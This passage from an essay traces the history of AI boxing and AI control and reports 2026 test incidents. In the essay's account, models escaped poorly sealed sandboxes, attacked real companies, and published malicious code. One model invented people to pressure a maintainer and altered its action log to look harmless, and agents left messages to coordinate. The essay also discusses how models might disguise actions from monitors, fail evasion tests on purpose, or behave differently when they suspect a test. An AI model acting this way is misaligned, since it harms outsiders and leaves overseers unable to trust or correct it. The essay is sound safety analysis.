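OpenAI's conduct in 2026 gives the worry some support. In September, the company paused training and testing of its most capable models after an agent got out of a test environment, so a visible failure did lead to caution. But a safeguard that catches an attempt also leaves a record of it, which may frighten people even if no one was hurt. Another commenter hoped that controlled AI would help produce convincing evidence of danger before superintelligence arrived. That evidence can have an effect only if companies disclose it.

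Other critics expected companies to use the same techniques to speed up work on superintelligence. They argued that if controlled AI makes all AI research ten times faster, including alignment research, alignment is no more likely to be solved before superintelligence is built. A defender replied that this objection applies to anything that gives developers more options, though that "isn't to say that it's wrong". The defender added that control was never meant as a complete plan. The critics wanted advocates of control to campaign for a pause as well.

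Billy Brown's moral complaint of 1999 reappeared in the same discussion. One participant described a vast apparatus of surveillance and enslavement for getting work out of misaligned minds, and would accept it only if it would save the world. Someone sympathized but replied that the techniques seem wrong only if it is wrong to frustrate an AI's desire to take over. But if the AI has interests, people could also wrong it through the work they demand, just as they can wrong a prisoner through forced labor as well as confinement.

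Yudkowsky goes further and objects that an AI able to solve alignment would already be too capable to trust with the job. In his 2022 essay *AGI Ruin*, he argued that no AI output is both powerful enough to save the world and simple enough for people to check before they use it. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), he and Nate Soares called for an international halt to developing superintelligence.

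Control's proponents answer that an untrusted AI does not have to provide the whole solution. One of them described an "exit plan" in which people use controlled systems to develop trustworthy ones, which can replace human safety researchers but are not superintelligent and would then take on the harder problem. This plan requires less of the controlled systems, and people could check much of their work piece by piece. But people would eventually have to decide that an AI deserves their trust, which is the judgement that control was supposed to let them postpone.

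### The ceiling its proponents accept

Greenblatt and Shlegeris expect that it will be impossible to ensure the safety of "wildly superintelligent AIs" without relying on alignment or on some other method that looks inside the model. Most control measures are based on what a model does, so they depend on the most capable AI not being too far ahead of the people and weaker models that check it.

The ten-step example shows how quickly protection can weaken as that gap widens. If a more capable model disguises each step so well that overseers have only a 3 per cent chance of noticing it, all ten steps go unnoticed about 74 per cent of the time, compared with 3 per cent in the original example. Better checking models would help, but developers would need reason to trust those too.

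Control researchers largely agree with Vinge and Yudkowsky about superintelligence, but disagree with them about whether the period before it is long and important enough to be worth protecting. Nobody knows exactly how capable a model can become before control stops working, and the limit will probably be lower in fields where good work is hard to recognise.

### Limits on how far AI may go

If control works only while the gap stays small, one response is to keep the gap small. On 23 November 2026, Stanciuc reported a proposal of this kind by Jakub Pachocki in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*. A week later, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, expanded on it in the company's *People must remain in control of the future*.

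They proposed that limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people should change over time, and could loosen as safety methods improved and people's own abilities grew. Developers should demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, they wanted the first threshold to depend on whether people can still monitor what the models do. That is close to the ceiling that Greenblatt and Shlegeris described.

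Altman and Brockman thought that an AI with good goals would still need limits. In a passage quoted in Faisal's *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (2026), they wrote that even a perfectly aligned AI might be beyond human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding. Yudkowsky had argued nearly the reverse in 2001, when he put his hopes in an AI that people would not need to restrain, even though they would be unable to.

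Altman and Brockman gave no figure for the first limit, and did not say who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. The education technologist Stephen Downes (2026), in a commentary under the same title, called the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That is a fair description so far, though they did suggest a measure.

The measure is perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. A computer shows the model a passage one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and records the probability p that it gave to each token that actually came next. For N tokens, the usual definitions are

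loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

perplexity = e^loss

A model that gives every correct token a probability of one in twenty has a perplexity of 20, as if it were choosing at random among twenty options. Lower perplexity is better. Developers measure perplexity after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge quantity of text.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed the proposal and published Anthropic's own loss figures, but saw three drawbacks in basing a limit on loss. One is that loss misses reinforcement learning, the later stage in which developers reward a model for solving problems, writing code and behaving as an assistant should. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) gives the figures Kaplan used for OpenAI's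 models, with scores from an index Anthropic uses to measure overall capability.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.88 | 137 |

A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and let through o3, which is more capable.

The other drawbacks Kaplan raised concern how developers would respond. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), he argued that a company could change its training to make the loss look worse without weakening the model, at almost no cost. A limit on pretraining alone would also push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks carries a greater risk of misalignment. Anthropic has evidence that faulty reinforcement learning exercises contributed to some of the year's test incidents.

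He also disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ calculations to train, many of them far fewer. This is relevant to James Rogers's 2000 proposal to limit an AI's computing power, because developers have evidently made models considerably more capable without more hardware. However, Kaplan still thinks computing power may be the most important resource in AI research.

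Kaplan wanted to track three more things alongside loss: a model's overall capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. The evasion test comes closest to what control researchers need to know, because it compares the model with its overseers, whereas perplexity describes only the model. A model could also distort the evasion test more easily, by recognising it and failing on purpose. Kaplan linked these measures to Amodei's proposal that companies wait for a time after training a new model before using it to build a stronger one.

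Measures like these would partly meet the demand by critics of control for limits on the AI research that control makes safer to carry out. The limits would have to bind competitors. Drexler doubted in 1986 that inspectors could police such an agreement, and Kaplan's answer is to place outside auditors inside the companies. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows how that can work and where it is weak. METR got extensive access and published its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to keep it from other AI developers. Under a shared limit, those developers would have to slow down based on an inspector's conclusions without seeing the evidence for them.

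## Test environments that were not sealed

Companies usually test AI models for dangerous abilities in a sandbox, the closest current equivalent to the boxes of the early debate. They often switch off a model's usual safeguards to find out the most it could do to help a criminal. In the summer of 2026, several of these companies disclosed that models had reached strangers' computers during such tests.

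### Four exercises on the open internet

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed three incidents it had found by searching 141,006 test runs. In August it found a fourth, from January, that the search had missed. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

The models were playing "capture the flag", an exercise in which they had to break into a computer and retrieve hidden information. Anthropic told them that they had no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up, which an outside testing company had built, left them online. Nobody told them which systems they were allowed to attack. Each run involved about 10 to 34 hours of work.

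| Model | What it took the real systems for | What it did | How the incident ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Part of a simulated internet | Published a malicious software package, which 15 outside systems installed, and got into a security company's database | The session ran out of time |
| Unreleased research model | Other contestants' targets in a replica of the internet | Broke into an unrelated organisation's system | The model recognised a real company and stopped |
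| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | A real company taking part in the exercise | Downloaded user data and deleted records | The company's system stopped responding |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Part of the exercise | Took over a stranger's machine and read one person's private information | The model used up its computing allowance |

Brian Atkins's imaginary corporation of 1998 cut its machine off from every other computer, and Anthropic believed it had done the same. Lampson had warned that people confining a program would overlook obscure channels, such as the size of a bill. In Anthropic's case, the channel was the internet, an obvious one. TechSpot mentions a misunderstanding and quotes Anthropic as calling the incident a "failure of operational security".

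In July Anthropic treated the incidents mainly as failures of that kind, because the models kept writing that the internet was simulated. By September it regretted having believed those statements. Its researchers had shown fresh copies of Mythos 5 the results the original had received, one at a time and without the surrounding context. The copies judged that 79 per cent of the results probably came from real systems, while the original had clearly interpreted its results that way in only about 1 per cent of its actions.

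The researchers concluded that Mythos 5 had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it continue, and had been reckless about the harm it might do. Its reasoning would probably also have misled one of the company's automated monitors. The monitor would then have been like the gatekeeper in the early boxing debate, whom an AI persuades to let it out, except that Mythos 5 was apparently not trying to persuade anyone.

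### Internet access by design

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately connected the models it was testing to the internet to give them the same tools as a human attacker. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise by seven models in July 2026. In ten of those runs, models took a total of 19 actions against real people or organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 went beyond its task in nine of its 43 runs.

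In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project and invented people to press the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm. But it noted that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented a worse outcome.

Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, found the attacks "entirely unsurprising" because AISI had given the models internet access and turned off the filters that block hacking. Those conditions made the attacks possible but don't explain why the models attacked strangers. Nobody had told the models to deceive anyone, and AISI had run tests under similar conditions before without seeing a model try to manipulate real people.

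AISI also stressed that no model had escaped. None of the models tried to break through the sandbox, which was there to protect the institute's systems. They did their damage through a channel the institute had opened to make the test more useful. Billy Brown described the same weakness in 1999, when he wrote that people who confine an AI breach their own security every time they use its work.

Two more companies confirmed incidents soon afterwards. CNN reported Meta's in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (August 2026). *The Indian Express* reported Google's in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (September 2026).

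An OpenAI agent broke out of its sandbox and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. In *When AI doesn’t know the target is real*, McKerchar, who writes for the security company Sophos, called this "more of a containment story than an attacker story". He thinks the established basics of computer security still decide how such cases turn out. That is encouraging about today's models, but it offers little reassurance about a superintelligence, which might find weaknesses that no security company knows about.

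AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AISI, 2026) reports that AISI was able to resume most of its testing by 1 October, after restricting internet access and adding real-time monitoring of each run. Later that month AISI (2026) wrote that test environments must prevent harm whether or not the models in them behave as expected, a principle consistent with Atkins's views in 1998.

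### What a rate of 3 per cent measures

Anthropic also tests its models in a sandbox it has deliberately weakened. Help Net Security reported the results in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (November 2026). Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39 per cent of scenarios, compared with 3.3 per cent for Opus 5.5 and 3.1 per cent for Mythos 5.2.

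Because the testers made the openings themselves, these figures measure how often a model uses an opening it finds, not whether it could make one in a sealed sandbox. A model with a low rate might be very good at breaking out but rarely inclined to, and one with a high rate might be unable to escape any sandbox that was properly sealed.

The figures are most useful for comparing models under the same conditions. A fall from 39 per cent to about 3 is too large to be due to chance in a test of any reasonable size. The difference between 3.1 and 3.3 per cent is far too small to rank two models, since it would mean 31 cases against 33 in a thousand scenarios.

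Estimating the number of real incidents from a test rate is much harder. Suppose a company gives its agents a million tasks a day, and one task in ten thousand offers an opening like those in the test. The agents would meet 100 openings a day and take about three of them at Mythos 5.2's rate, or 39 at Mythos 5's. But the one in ten thousand is a guess, and if the true figure is a hundred times higher or lower, the number of incidents will be too.

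A model can also behave well in one kind of test and badly in another. Anthropic built two further sets of simulated tests after its incidents. In one, a model could finish its work only by going outside its sandbox, and Mythos 5.1 never tried to. In the other, the model faced a capture-the-flag exercise with no permitted solution, and Mythos 5.1 did something severely harmful in 33 per cent of runs, compared with 82 per cent for Mythos 5. Anthropic warned that these rates were probably higher than an ordinary test would produce, because the AI running the simulation was trying to provoke bad behaviour.

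### Models that suspect a test

Evaluation awareness, a model's suspicion that it is being tested, makes all such figures harder to interpret. A model that behaves well only when it suspects a test will look safer than it is. However, the suspicion can be wrong, and it doesn't necessarily change what the model does.

AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 per cent of cases. Anthropic also found that Mythos 5.2 voiced this suspicion more often than other recent Claude models, and acknowledged that this makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict.

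Suppose a model suspects a test in 90 per cent of scenarios and never trespasses in those. If its overall trespass rate is 3.1 per cent, its rate in the other 10 per cent, where it suspects nothing, is 31 per cent. That would put it close to Mythos 5, despite its much better overall score.

A test can also make models look worse than they are if they recognise it and misbehave because they think nobody can get hurt. In Anthropic's simulated capture-the-flag tests, the newer models did serious harm only after writing, correctly, that their surroundings were fake. Mythos 5.2's 3.1 per cent could therefore be too low or too high, and we can't tell which from the figure alone.

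AISI had encountered a more familiar version of this problem in April, when it tested whether two Claude models would sabotage safety research. Neither attempted to do so spontaneously, but AISI could not rule out that awareness of the test had changed their behavior.

The 96 per cent figure doesn't show that Mythos 5.2 can tell tests from real use, either. The model can raise the possibility that it is being tested without believing it, and if it also raised it in 96 per cent of real tasks, it would only be habitually suspicious. If it raised the possibility in 5 per cent of real tasks, its suspicion would distinguish tests from real use very well, and its behaviour in tests would be a poor guide to its behaviour elsewhere. So testers also need the figure for real use.

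A fair comparison takes some care, because either the task or its surroundings may reveal that it is a test. In November 2025 AISI reran tasks that its own staff had given to a coding agent, this time inside its test set-up. Because the tasks were real, anything that still looked artificial had to come from the set-up. By April 2026, Souly, Kirk and colleagues had test scenarios that models could not reliably distinguish from real use (*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, 2026). But the 96 per cent that AISI reported eight months later suggests that testers have to keep improving their scenarios as models change.

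### Taking the real world for a simulation

Bradbury's 1999 plan depended on an AI believing in the simulated world around it, and Brown replied that a careful observer would notice the defects. Models now regularly notice such defects. They can also find out about the people behind a test, as Yudkowsky predicted. In April 2026 AISI put an agent called OpenClaw in a sandbox and tried to hide where it was running. The agent still named the institute, inferred who one of its human operators was, and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research.

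Yudkowsky imagined a superintelligence that would deduce its makers' motives from its own design. OpenClaw is much less capable, but unlike Bradbury's AI, it had a lot of information about the outside world from the start. The experiment therefore supports Brown's claim that a useful AI will know about its situation, but it does not show whether an AI raised without such information could work out its situation.

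The Extropians did not discuss what would happen if an AI mistook the real world for a fake one. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reported that, in the UK case, Mythos 5 wrote that the website it was using was "genuinely real". It still concluded that the developers it met there were part of the exercise.

Training may have encouraged this mistake. Models learn many of their skills in simulated workplaces and on imitation websites, so a model that is unsure where it is has good reason to guess that it is in another simulation. Anthropic also found that in about one in 4,000 of Mythos 5's training exercises, the model excused reckless or dishonest behaviour on the grounds that nothing was real, which was true of those exercises.

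Past experience can't excuse all of it, however. Suppose a model starts out 99 per cent sure that it is in a simulation, then sees something ten times as likely in the real world as in a simulation. It should now be about 91 per cent sure. A second independent sign of the same strength should bring that down to about 50 per cent, and a third to about 9 per cent. Mythos 5 saw far more than three such signs, yet it became less willing to admit that it might be affecting real people as the run went on.

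This creates a difficulty for anyone who wants to keep an AI in a simulated world. Bradbury's AI could do no harm while it was inside, whatever it believed. But relying on simulations teaches a model to expect them, and if its keepers later put it to work outside, it may treat real people as part of a simulation. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recommend that testers treat bad conduct as important evidence of misalignment even when a model says that it is in a simulation. They are right, because pilots can safely crash in a flight simulator only since they always know whether they are in the air, whereas these models did not always know whether their actions were real.

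### Recklessness or escape

The early writers feared an AI that would want its freedom and plan its escape. Anthropic and AISI instead blame human error and a model that kept trying to finish its task. In its four cases, Anthropic found no sign that a model had pursued any other goal, worked with other agents or tried to evade oversight.

The best evidence for their reading is how models behaved when they had a way to give up. After the early version of Opus 4.6 accidentally put its target out of reach, it tried eight times to abandon the exercise, but a fault in the set-up kept it going. Anthropic also reran part of the research model's incident with an added instruction that let the model stop without penalty if its environment was broken. When the rerun began just after the model had lost its target, it gave up every time, within four steps. A model trying to escape would have had no reason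 to give up while it could still reach the internet.

Telling the models clearly what was off limits also changed their behaviour. Mythos 5 stopped in 90 per cent of reruns when the researchers added a reminder of the exercise's limits immediately before its next step, but in only 40 per cent when they added it three steps earlier. Opus 4.7 left the real company alone in every rerun after a direct note that it had no permission. These models seem to have simply continued what they were already doing, which is dangerous but doesn't require a plan.

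Anthropic had developed training exercises that reward a model for accepting that a task is impossible, but it left them out of the final version of Mythos 5. There was weak evidence that they made the model lazy, and employees found the version without them much more usable. The company now calls leaving them out a mistake. Vinge assumed in his argument from competition that safety makes a machine less able, but in this case the exercises apparently did not reduce the model's ability.

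AISI separately reviewed hacking tests and found that models cheated in all of them. According to The Decoder, it concluded that the amount of cheating depends substantially on how developers train a model, and "not just raw capability". If so, developers can reduce cheating without making their models weaker, and the lower rates for Anthropic's newer models may be a sign that Anthropic has done this. But the newer models also say more often that they are being tested. Anthropic and AISI disagree over whether training or awareness of the test explains the improvement, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

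The innocent explanation fits the UK case less well. When someone publicly challenged Mythos 5's code, the model altered the record of its actions to make them look harmless and considered continuing under a new name. One agent left messages offering to work with others on the same exercise, and later agents found and used what it had left. In some runs, a mistake in AISI's instructions led the model to wrongly believe that the exercise had no permitted solution, but it also attacked strangers in runs where it had what it needed to solve the exercise properly.

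In simulated replays of the UK case, Mythos 5 attacked no less often when told that its target was a real person with no part in the exercise. Järviniemi and colleagues found that it frequently attacked even where it said, when asked, that this would harm real people. In Anthropic's own case, by contrast, the model never published its package to a system when it was told unmistakably that the system was real. The replays are weaker evidence than they look, because the person was not real and the model may not have believed the researchers. Still, if the model attacks people it describes as real, not knowing that they are real can't fully explain the attacks.

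There are also hints that Mythos 5's answers left out information the model had. It acknowledged possible harm in 27 per cent of its answers when researchers described the answer as a private note, and in 13 per cent otherwise. Tools that translate a model's internal activity into words found signs that Mythos 5 represented the internet as real at 19 per cent of the points where it called the internet simulated. But those tools sometimes produce false descriptions, and Anthropic considers the result weak.

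The 2026 models went outside their exercises for much the same reason that Dan Clemmensen gave in 1998, when he argued that almost any goal gives an AI a reason to seek more means of reaching it. His argument did not require an AI to want freedom. Even the deception in the UK case served the exercise, and none of this amounts to a plan for freedom. These cases are evidence for his version of the danger and against Brown's warning about captives who hate their keepers.

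Finding no planned escape in so many transcripts is less reassuring than it seems, because the searches were most likely to catch models that left plenty of signs, and Lampson observed that a leak generally leaves none. Mythos 5 wrote out its intentions for hours in a record that its operators could read. Even so, Anthropic found its four incidents only by reviewing old records, and the one from January went unnoticed for about seven months.

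## What became of each early proposal

Six proposals for confining an AI came up repeatedly between 1986 and 2004. Developers still use some version of each, but usually for a shorter time, or for a smaller part of the AI's work, than its proposer intended.

| Early proposal | Fate | Present form | Main reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A simulated world that keeps the AI ignorant | Dropped as a permanent home, revived for tests | Staged tasks that last hours or days | Useful models already know a great deal about people |
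| A building with no network | Dropped for everyday work, kept for some tests | Sandboxes with little or no outside access | Most paid work requires access to other systems |
| Human approval of each output | Kept in part | People check selected actions and software checks the rest | Labour costs and delays |
| A single narrow channel | Mostly dropped | Jobs with short answers, or answers a computer can check | Most customers want long answers |
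| Suspension at signs of sabotage | Kept | Automatic stops that affect one session | A short stop costs little, even if the alarm is false |
| Several gatekeepers in place of one | Revived | A mixture of people and AI checkers | One mistake no longer defeats the whole safeguard |

### Simulated worlds and sealed buildings

Bradbury designed his simulated world for programs that evolve, which might develop without learning that people exist. The Singularity Institute had little use for such a world because it meant to design its AI deliberately. Its director, Atkins, told the Extropians in October 2000 that the institute had no plans to use evolutionary programming. The idea lost most of its remaining appeal with language models, because they are trained on text about computers, laboratories and experiments before anyone can place them in a simulation.

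Researchers still use simulation, but for testing models. Bradbury wanted a false world to prevent harm, whereas a tester builds one to see whether a model would do harm. The tester only has to fool the model for the length of the test, and loses a measurement if the model sees through the scenario, while the same failure would have removed the main protection Bradbury's keepers had.

Atkins imagined a corporation that would keep its AI in a sealed building while using it against rivals. Today's agents could do little of their work there, since a programming agent has to fetch software and a customer service agent has to look up orders. Part of Atkins's precaution survives because companies still secure the computers that hold their models. They do this mainly to prevent theft, but it also makes it harder for a model to copy itself elsewhere.

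By 2016 researchers had a more modest use for isolation. In *The AGI Containment Problem*, Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy (2016) wanted a container in which developers could test an AI before they understood its motives or abilities. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of the intellectual work people can. They warned that disconnecting a computer is costly, and that developers may reconnect it themselves to work around a technical problem. They also saw that checking whether an AI is safe to test might itself be unsafe, as several companies found in 2026.

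### What it costs to approve every action

Drexler's 1986 proposal for a sealed laboratory included a public safety review to give people time to think before anyone built a design. Such a review suits a machine that produces a few important designs a year better than an agent that takes a stream of small actions, most of them as trivial as opening a file.

If a company's agents took 100,000 actions a day and a person needed 30 seconds to check each one, checking them all would take about 833 hours. The company would need about 104 people working eight hours without a break, every day of the year. Approval would also slow the agents down. An agent that needed 300 actions to repair a program would spend two and a half hours waiting, even if a reviewer was always free.

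The reviewers would also be bored. If one action in 10,000 is harmful, the agents take ten harmful actions a day, and each reviewer sees one about every ten shifts, after approving some 10,000 harmless ones. People do not stay alert for events that rare. Airport baggage screeners have the same difficulty, and some airports insert fake images of weapons to keep them attentive.

If an AI checker instead reads everything first and sends the most suspicious 1 per cent to a person, that person has 1,000 checks to do, which takes a little over eight hours. If the checker flags nine of the ten harmful actions and the person recognises 80 per cent of those, they stop about seven a day. The 104 reviewers would have stopped eight, if they were equally good at recognising harm. The company lets through about one more harmful action a day but saves 825 hours of labour. The difference may be smaller,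 because nearly one in a hundred of the flagged actions is harmful, which makes it easier for the person to stay alert.

Review therefore became selective and partly automated. The doubtful assumption is that the checker flags nine in ten harmful actions. A company might measure that rate on accidents, and it could fall sharply against a model that deliberately makes its harmful actions look ordinary. A second person who spends each day checking a random 1 per cent of the unflagged actions would find a missed harmful one about every four months. Random checks are good at revealing common failures, but a single rare action can do serious damage. Companies therefore have good reason to require a person's approval in advance for the few actions that nobody can undo, such as large payments or the deletion of records.

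### Channels, off switches and committees

In 2002, Yudkowsky described the narrow channel as sealed hardware with one line to the original programmers. Babcock and colleagues accepted that limiting an AI to a few multiple-choice answers could stop it from persuading people to release it, but thought this would "severely hamper the AGI's usefulness". It would also make the AI harder to develop and study, since researchers learn about a system by reading its output. Companies later built chatbots that write at length to anyone who asks.

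A narrow channel still makes sense when the answer is short. A bank that asks a model whether a payment looks fraudulent needs only a yes or a no. Some opponents of superintelligence have revived the oracle as a policy. *Keep The Future Human*, which argues against building AGI and superintelligence, recommends keeping useful kinds of AI, including "smart and general passive 'oracles'" and systems made of several parts that people can monitor. A passive oracle takes no action in the world but can still write a great deal, so this policy limits persuasion less than the old proposals did. The computer scientist Stuart Russell came closer to those proposals in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, where he wrote that if superintelligence were only a decade away, developers should build an oracle with no internet access and restricted answers.

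The proposal to suspend an AI at signs of sabotage has changed less than any other, despite an uncertain start. When Spike Jones asked about an off switch in November 2000, someone on the Singularity Institute's side replied that the institute had no current plans for one. By June 2001, Yudkowsky was recommending an automatic shutdown for any program that made too many improvements to itself.

Bradbury would have suspended or deleted the AI itself. Companies more often stop a single session, because alarms for rare events are mostly false. Suppose a monitor checks a million sessions a day, ten of which involve sabotage. If it catches nine of those and wrongly flags one innocent session in a thousand, it raises about 1,009 alarms, of which fewer than 1% are genuine. That is too little evidence to justify deleting an AI, but pausing a session for review delays the user by only a few minutes.

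Withdrawing a whole model is a bigger decision because every customer loses it at once. Governments have become interested in the power to do this. In September 2026, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed an executive order on AI rules that may lead to a "kill switch".

At first, nobody tested the idea of a committee of gatekeepers. Yudkowsky listed several versions for other people to try. In one, the AI would have to persuade every member of a committee, or a majority. In another, each member could physically release the AI but was allowed to do so only jointly with the others. The AI could speak to any member in secret, and that member could report the conversation to the rest, truthfully or not. Yudkowsky said he had no time for anything so complicated, and that anyone who wanted to try it would have to do so without him.

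The secret conversations in the proposal for a human committee would have shown whether colleagues protect one another or merely give the AI more people to persuade. In 2014, Bostrom's *Superintelligence* suggested a committee of AIs instead. Developers would build several slightly different oracles, and people would see an answer only if all the oracles agreed. Developers now combine the two approaches and use both people and AI systems as checkers.

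A second checker helps less if it makes the same mistakes as the first. Suppose each of two checkers misses one harmful action in ten. If their misses are independent, one harmful action in a hundred gets past both. If half of each checker's misses come from a shared blind spot, more than five in a hundred get past both. AI checkers trained on much the same text may well share blind spots, so adding more of them may reduce the risk by less than it would if their misses were independent.

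### What the early writers lacked

None of these calculations was possible in 1999, because nobody had the figures. Billy Brown could argue that an AI would find flaws in its box, and Atkins could answer that strict procedures would hold, but neither could say how often procedures failed. Without failure rates, nobody could work out whether a second guard was worth adding, and people kept arguing about whether a perfect box was possible. Researchers can now measure how often a safeguard fails, at least against the models and attacks they have tried.

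The early writers also had no AI overseers, though Drexler had proposed them in 1986. The overseers in the Extropians' debates were people, who could not keep up with a fast AI. An AI overseer can read as quickly as the model it watches, and a company can run thousands of copies of it, but it must also be able to understand what it reads.

Their tests were also limited. Yudkowsky's games put a person in the AI's place, but only to test persuasion, and secrecy kept other people from learning how a gatekeeper had failed. In 2016 Babcock and colleagues proposed "red-team events", in which a security researcher would take the AI's position and see what they could do. "Red team" is a military and computer security term for people who attack their own side's defences to improve them. Such a test can show the defenders faults to repair before they try again, but it can't reveal attacks that only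 a superintelligence would think of.

### Inheritance, reinvention and computer security

AI control resembles these proposals, and its researchers may have taken the shared ideas from the boxing debate or arrived at them independently. Both groups may also have borrowed from computer security, where researchers had worked on confining programs since the 1970s. Citations, researchers' careers and shared vocabulary help distinguish these explanations, but none is conclusive on its own.

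Babcock and colleagues provide the clearest evidence of direct inheritance before control research began. Their bibliography has 19 entries, of which five belong to the boxing debate:

- Yudkowsky's page on the AI-box games
- Justin Corwin's July 2002 message to SL4 about his own games
- Christiano's post on cryptographic boxes
- Tuxedage's report of two wins
- Yampolskiy's paper on confinement

Another six references concern ordinary computer security, including intrusion detection and hardware faults. The bibliography includes nothing from the Extropians list or by Drexler, Vinge or Lampson. So the paper drew on the games and the later theory from the boxing debate, but there is no sign that it drew on Bradbury's simulation or Atkins's building.

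The three researchers also thought earlier proposals, including those of Yampolskiy, Yudkowsky and Christiano, were too burdensome for competitive projects, and they asked instead whether less burdensome measures could still reduce the risk. Seven years later, Redwood's researchers asked much the same thing about language models. The resemblance does not prove that they got the question from Babcock and colleagues. A bibliography shows what its authors knew about, but people also pick up ideas in conversation and forget where they heard them.

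Researchers' careers provide stronger links between the early proposals and today's work. Christiano asked in 2010 which jobs people could safely give a hostile AI, and in 2016 he co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, an influential research agenda. Before moving to Redwood, Buck Shlegeris worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded under an earlier name. Shlegeris almost certainly heard about AI boxes there.

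*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) traces AI control back through *Concrete Problems* to Bostrom and Yudkowsky. This account is convincing as a history of a community but less convincing as a history of an idea. *Concrete Problems* (2016) lists five problems: harmful side effects, AI that games its rewards, oversight of work that is expensive to check, safe exploration, and conditions that differ from training. Oversight, which the review-cost example illustrates, comes closest to control, but an AI's work can be expensive to check even when the AI isn't trying to defeat its checkers. Christiano's question about the hostile genie is a closer ancestor of control because it assumes an adversary.

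Only Drexler made a proposal in the first period and was still developing it after language models arrived. He argued from the University of Oxford that safety research had long centred on a single rational superintelligence with narrow goals. He wanted more attention to "organizing AI systems that usually do approximately what humans intend". This approach requires less of each system than his 1986 scheme of mutual checks did, because a system that usually does roughly the right thing can still be useful in a larger arrangement.

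Old words have survived too, sometimes with new meanings. *Safeguarded AI Meeting* (2025) describes a British research programme, directed by David Dalrymple, based on the idea of "a mathematical box that can contain a powerful genie". The programme aims to build a "gatekeeper", here an AI rather than a person, that uses scientific models of the world and mathematical proofs to work out the risks of other AI agents. The goal is to provide numerical safety guarantees like those in nuclear power and passenger aviation. Control researchers more often speak of monitors, audits and red teams, terms from security and accounting.

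Computer security explains several of the resemblances without any influence from the mailing lists. A security engineer who had never heard of the Extropians would probably begin with the same measures. In 1975 the computer scientists Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder recommended that a system check every attempt to reach a protected object, give each program only the access it needs, and require two keys instead of one where possible. These recommendations correspond closely to human approval, Ross Finlayson's access controls and the committee of gatekeepers. Babcock and colleagues acknowledged the connection to computer security, calling containment a special case of dealing with untrusted code.

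Of the early proposals, the simulated world is the most likely to have been reinvented. Bradbury proposed it in 1999, Chalmers in 2009 and a LessWrong newcomer in 2010, and the Extropians' threads could not be found through Google until 2012. All three could also have got the idea from fiction. *The Matrix* was released about seven months before Bradbury's message, and Chalmers borrowed the film's red pills.

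lukeprog, whose real name is Luke Muehlhauser, gave a good reason to care about such questions. When he published his timeline of early ideas in 2012, Wei Dai doubted that it had been worth the time, since knowing who thought of something first does little to improve the future. Muehlhauser answered that the history could reduce "unwarranted hero worship" and show how often people reach the same conclusions independently. If several people independently think of confining an AI in a simulation, the idea is probably an obvious one, and the next person to propose it deserves to hear the known objections. A week after expressing his doubts, Dai made the searchable copy of the Extropians' archive.

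Muehlhauser had also hoped to find a good idea that was new to him, but found none. His timeline ends in 1993, before nearly all the surviving discussions of boxing. Finlayson's access controls would have been a reasonable candidate for such an idea. The evidence suggests that control researchers took their central question from people who took part in the older debate, and most of their practical measures from computer security.

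### Forum status, money and the choice of ideas

Whether anyone worked on a proposal depended on more than its merits. In *Field Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety*, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) describe an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. They trace its growth from the early 2000s and study how it sustains itself through forums and career advice, AI forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. Its members work in technology companies, universities and policy organisations, so their views spread well beyond the forums.

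The researchers illustrate this with an imaginary computer science student who joins a reading group, reads *Superintelligence*, follows the forums and takes a job building language models. In 2015 the student would have learned from Bostrom that capability control was at best temporary. The student would also have seen from votes on LessWrong, like those against simulated worlds, which ideas looked like a beginner's, and an ambitious student has little reason to spend two years on such an idea. This could have discouraged work on boxes even among people who thought a temporary safeguard was worth having.

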